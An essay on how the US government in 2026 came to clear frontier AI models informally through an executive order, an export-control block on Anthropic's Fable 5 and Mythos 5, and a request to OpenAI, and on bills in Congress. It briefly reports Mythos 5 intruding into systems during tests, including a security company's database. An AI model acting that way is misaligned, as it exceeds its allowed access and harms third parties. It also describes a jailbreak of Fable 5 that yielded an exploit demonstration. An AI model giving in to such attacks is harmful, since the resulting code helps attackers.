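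## The United States in 2026: clearance of named models, and bills to put it into law

Axios' *AI+ Government* recalled in June 2026 that President Trump's administration had come into office promising to get the government out of the AI industry's way. By early July, its officials were deciding when the public could use particular models, although no statute required developers to seek their approval. The practice developed in less than four weeks from a voluntary testing scheme, an export-control letter to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

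### A voluntary scheme with a secret threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Adam Conner traces the government's response in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to write classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models reach that level.

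The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

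The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was good at designing biological weapons but poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have it before everyone else.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing. It notes that early review could help agencies find dangerous uses before a model is released to the public, but that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

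### The block on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

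On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* later described a copy of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

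Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller explanation at the end of the month. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, the block removed Fable 5 because of an ability that other publicly available models also had.

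Commerce lifted the block in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the user was an organisation listed in an annex, or a foreign employee of a listed organisation or of Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Releasing Mythos 5 first, despite its weaker safeguards, makes sense as a judgement about deployments, because known organisations that defend critical infrastructure pose a smaller risk than hundreds of millions of strangers, even though Fable 5 refuses far more requests.

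The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic said its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding work. It said it had also promised the government early access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry.

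If the classifier blocked 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days partly to catch people who try to get past the classifier. An official who approved Fable 5 because of the classifier was therefore also relying on Anthropic's monitoring.

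### Export law used as a licensing statute

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a regulation about exports that may reach military intelligence services in particular countries, and on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Lawyers found problems with nearly every step of the legal argument.

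| What Commerce had to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| An AI model is a controlled technology | The department had never treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, in this way |
| Using a model over the internet counts as an export | Its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of software as outside export control |
| A foreigner who uses the model inside the United States receives an export too | The regulation requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user sees only the model's answers |
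| The danger from foreign military intelligence justifies the control | The regulation concerns listed countries, and the letter covered foreigners from every country |

Commerce's best reply is that access can transfer some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same regulations exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough effort. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign intelligence use a factual basis.

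Export law was also a poor fit for the danger officials saw in Fable 5. The letter barred foreign users, such as a British hospital or a Canadian engineer at Anthropic, but it would have let American criminals keep using the model legally. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The members asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs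 the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later the department withdrew the controls, which removed much of the practical reason for a court to rule. The department could still use the same legal theory again. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

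### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to give everyone access to its GPT-5.6 models at launch. On 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI instead released them to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

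| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after public release | Before release |
| Form of the intervention | A binding letter | A request |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | None needed, because OpenAI agreed |
| Restriction on the public | 12 June to 1 July (19 days) | 26 June to at least 8 July (12 days) |
| Official who announced the outcome | The commerce secretary | None; a news site reported it |

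Neither intervention quite fits the review the executive order describes. Fable 5 was already on sale at the time of the intervention. OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do before any partner received it, but the government then asked for a limited launch, and the order has no provision for holding a model back from the public. The framework meant to govern such reviews did not yet exist.

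The agencies finished the framework around the start of August, but the administration did not publish it. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that companies went to the White House on 4 August to discuss it, while Senate Democrats complained that the administration's approach lacked clarity. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced another order, which the president signed on 29 September, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Two weeks later the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed some of what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a developer that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments.

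### Can a developer say no?

The administration says the process is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. Developers "would be able to" engage with the government, and the order doesn't penalise those that don't. On this view, OpenAI listened to a reasonable request and decided for itself when to release GPT-5.6.

Conner calls the system de facto licensing, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only", and sees the letter to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Critics on the right had reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author argued, when the president signed the order, that it was really creating an involuntary system of preapproval, and considers the point proved by 26 June.

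Conner also sees a stark contradiction between the block and the order's disclaimer of licensing. The two conflict as policy, but probably not as law. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce relied on export law, so it did not need authority from the order. A careful lawyer could have warned Anthropic in early June that the promise of no licensing was much narrower than it sounded.

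The threat may also have worked differently from how Conner describes it. He writes of an administration punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, but Anthropic had not refused to take part. By its own account, it had worked with the government for weeks on the approach behind the order, and US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation alone would not protect them and that it was safer to wait for official approval. Waiting for approval is how a licensing system works, whatever the order calls it, and Lutnick's use of the word "approve" also suggests such a system.

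### Licensing by secret criteria

A developer preparing a new model in the autumn of 2026 could read little beyond the executive order. It would not know the threshold, what else the August framework requires, or what would count as an adequate response to a newly discovered jailbreak. It could ask the NSA whether its model was covered, but only after it had paid to build the model. Chinese officials also have wide discretion, but developers there know that 90 per cent of their test answers must be acceptable. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the American approvals to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a failure to hire experts in time.

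Delay adds to the uncertainty. If each version of a model went through the full 30 days of government access and then 12 days with partners, as GPT-5.6 did, Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 would have waited 126 days in total. Some of that time could overlap with the developer's own testing, but a developer can't plan the overlap without knowing when the waiting period starts or whether officials will want longer.

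Outsiders cannot check for equal treatment. The House members asked Commerce whether it had tested every model against the same standard, which was the right question because Anthropic had found the same abilities in models that stayed on sale. There may have been a good reason to treat Fable differently. Its safeguards protected abilities that weaker models lack, so officials might have feared that one flaw in them would be followed by a larger one. But the administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to designate a "supply chain risk" since February. Conner accepts that the block may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published reasons, nobody can tell whether a decision was sound or vindictive, which damages sound decisions too.

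California handled its Cruise suspension much better in this respect, because the public could read the DMV's reasons and Cruise could dispute them. Anthropic's letter became public because Bloomberg published it.

The choice of trusted partners also raises a fairness problem. Partners get the most capable models weeks before their competitors, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no established criteria decide who qualifies. If a large cybersecurity firm that is well known in Washington gets on the list and a smaller competitor doesn't, the large firm can find its customers' weaknesses with a tool the other can't buy. Conner gives a more alarming example: before an election, officials secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic one. The order's stated purpose of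 protecting critical infrastructure should rule that out, but nobody outside the process could verify that it had.

For developers, the advantage to large companies is less clear. A small firm whose models are not very good at hacking will presumably never reach the threshold. One that does reach it will struggle to match the dedicated teams and significant share of computing power that Anthropic promised in June. Any competitor can also report a jailbreak to officials, as Amazon's researchers in effect did, and a small company would find it much harder to survive 19 days without sales.

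Doubts about independence apply to everyone who judges the models. The NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. This would be an improvement and would keep the tests secret. But these centres depend on government sponsors, in several cases the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. That would make it hard for them to resist a political error, though they would be well placed to correct a technical one.

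The Commerce Department, which blocked Fable 5, also houses the government's main civilian testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says Lutnick created CAISI within his department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI itself might put it less strongly. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department blocked a model whose existing safeguards its own specialists rated very highly. Officials may have considered something the tests did not measure, such as the model's value to a foreign army, or they may have acted before asking the specialists.

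Foreign testers have an even weaker position. AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, but under the June letter its British staff would have needed an American licence to continue. Losing them would be a mistake, because AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 gave a far more worrying picture than Anthropic's search of its transcripts. Conner lists as an open question whether the August framework allows models to be shared with foreign testers. The block may also have made foreign customers warier. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that it undermined the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad, when other governments were already frustrated with American technology and wanted their own.

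### What can be said for acting without rules

The strongest defence of the block is its speed. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, whereas an ordinary federal rule takes many months. On 12 June, officials could not have known whether the Amazon technique opened the way to everything Mythos can do. If it had, the block would have been worth three weeks of inconvenience. Officials could reverse the block, and did, but nobody could have reversed a successful attack on a power grid.

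Mythos 5's intrusions during tests, which Anthropic disclosed later that summer, gave some support to the officials' caution. But the intrusions were a different danger from the one in the letter, and an export licence would not have prevented them.

There are also good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Attackers could learn which abilities officials fear most from a published list of those a model must not have. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a low score would then prove little. Volkswagen's engineers could cheat on the emissions test because they knew exactly what it looked like.

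The defenders can add that officials had no rule to apply. Anthropic itself writes that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak requires them to act. The obvious prescriptive rule, a ban on selling any model with a known jailbreak, would have shut down the whole industry if Anthropic is right to doubt that any developer can make a model fully resistant. Someone therefore had to judge how serious this jailbreak was. Kaplow's economic analysis of rules also favours case-by-case judgement here, because few developers make such models and officials were facing the problem for the first time.

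These arguments justify a fast decision and classified tests, but they don't explain why the framework's procedures were still unpublished in October. The government could disclose who decides, how long they may take, how a company can get a block lifted and where it can appeal, all without helping hackers. On 12 June, the need for speed was a good reason to act before explaining. By the 18th, when the House members asked for the evidence, the models were already off, so that reason no longer applied.

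Some of the criteria could also be public. Anthropic is drafting a way of scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scores are based on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official who cared most about ease of use could still have defended the block under such a scheme, but would have had to state that reason, and Anthropic could have disputed it.

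The companies that the scheme would govern are writing it, which is an obvious weakness. Much of the EU's standards work has the same weakness. A government that adopted the four questions would still have to decide what score justifies taking a product away from its users.

### Three proposals in Congress

The first serious attempt to give such powers a proper legal basis began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The June draft would have had auditors licensed by CAISI examine frontier developers, and set a penalty for developers of $1 million per violation. The trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that this could put trade secrets at risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four co-sponsors.

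Private auditors appeal to people who distrust both fixed rules and officials' discretion. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", and that a competitive market of verifiers would. Clark and Hadfield proposed such a market in 2020. This market would bring in expertise that the government lacks, but verifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient unless the agency that licenses them is willing to revoke their licences.

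By 4 December, three major proposals had been made, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, compared them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. They otherwise differ considerably. The last column of this table shows how each would have applied to the events of June.

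| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | What might have changed for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Officials could have blocked it under a law written for the purpose, but Anthropic would have had no binding standard to check it against beforehand |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Anthropic would have needed a yes before 9 June, and the Amazon report would have raised the question of withdrawing it |
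| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials could have asked evaluators who already knew the safeguards |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to a true licence. Its main advantage over the June practice is that developers would know they needed approval and could plan for it. But approval before release would not have settled the Fable 5 case, because the government had taken part in testing the model before launch and the trouble came from a technique that surfaced afterwards. As with California's driverless cars, the power to restrict a product already in use may matter more than the first approval, so the rules for withdrawing approval deserve at least as much attention from legislators as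 the rules for granting it.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would address the shortage of knowledge that Khan complained about. An official who has spent months inside a company can judge a report like Amazon's in hours. But evaluators who work there that long may adopt the developer's views, so they need a way to report to someone who doesn't share them. The liability provision would help victims of the summer's intrusions, such as the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered, without requiring anyone to specify safe behaviour in advance.

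The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, so most of the difficulty that existed in June remains. Congress would have authorised the government to block a dangerous model, but the regulator would still have to work out what "dangerous" means, model by model. That may be the right choice while so little is known, but it makes procedural safeguards more important. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to override it. Courts could review decisions based on secret tests, because judges can examine classified evidence in private. But if courts came to treat a model as protected speech, which one of the arguments in the Legion LegalTech lawsuit points towards, a classified threshold would be very hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's test for parade permits.

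None of these bills would replace the August framework soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Within weeks of the first executive order, OpenAI needed the government's informal agreement to release GPT-5.6 widely. Several more generations of models will probably reach the public before any statutory regulator is ready to review them.
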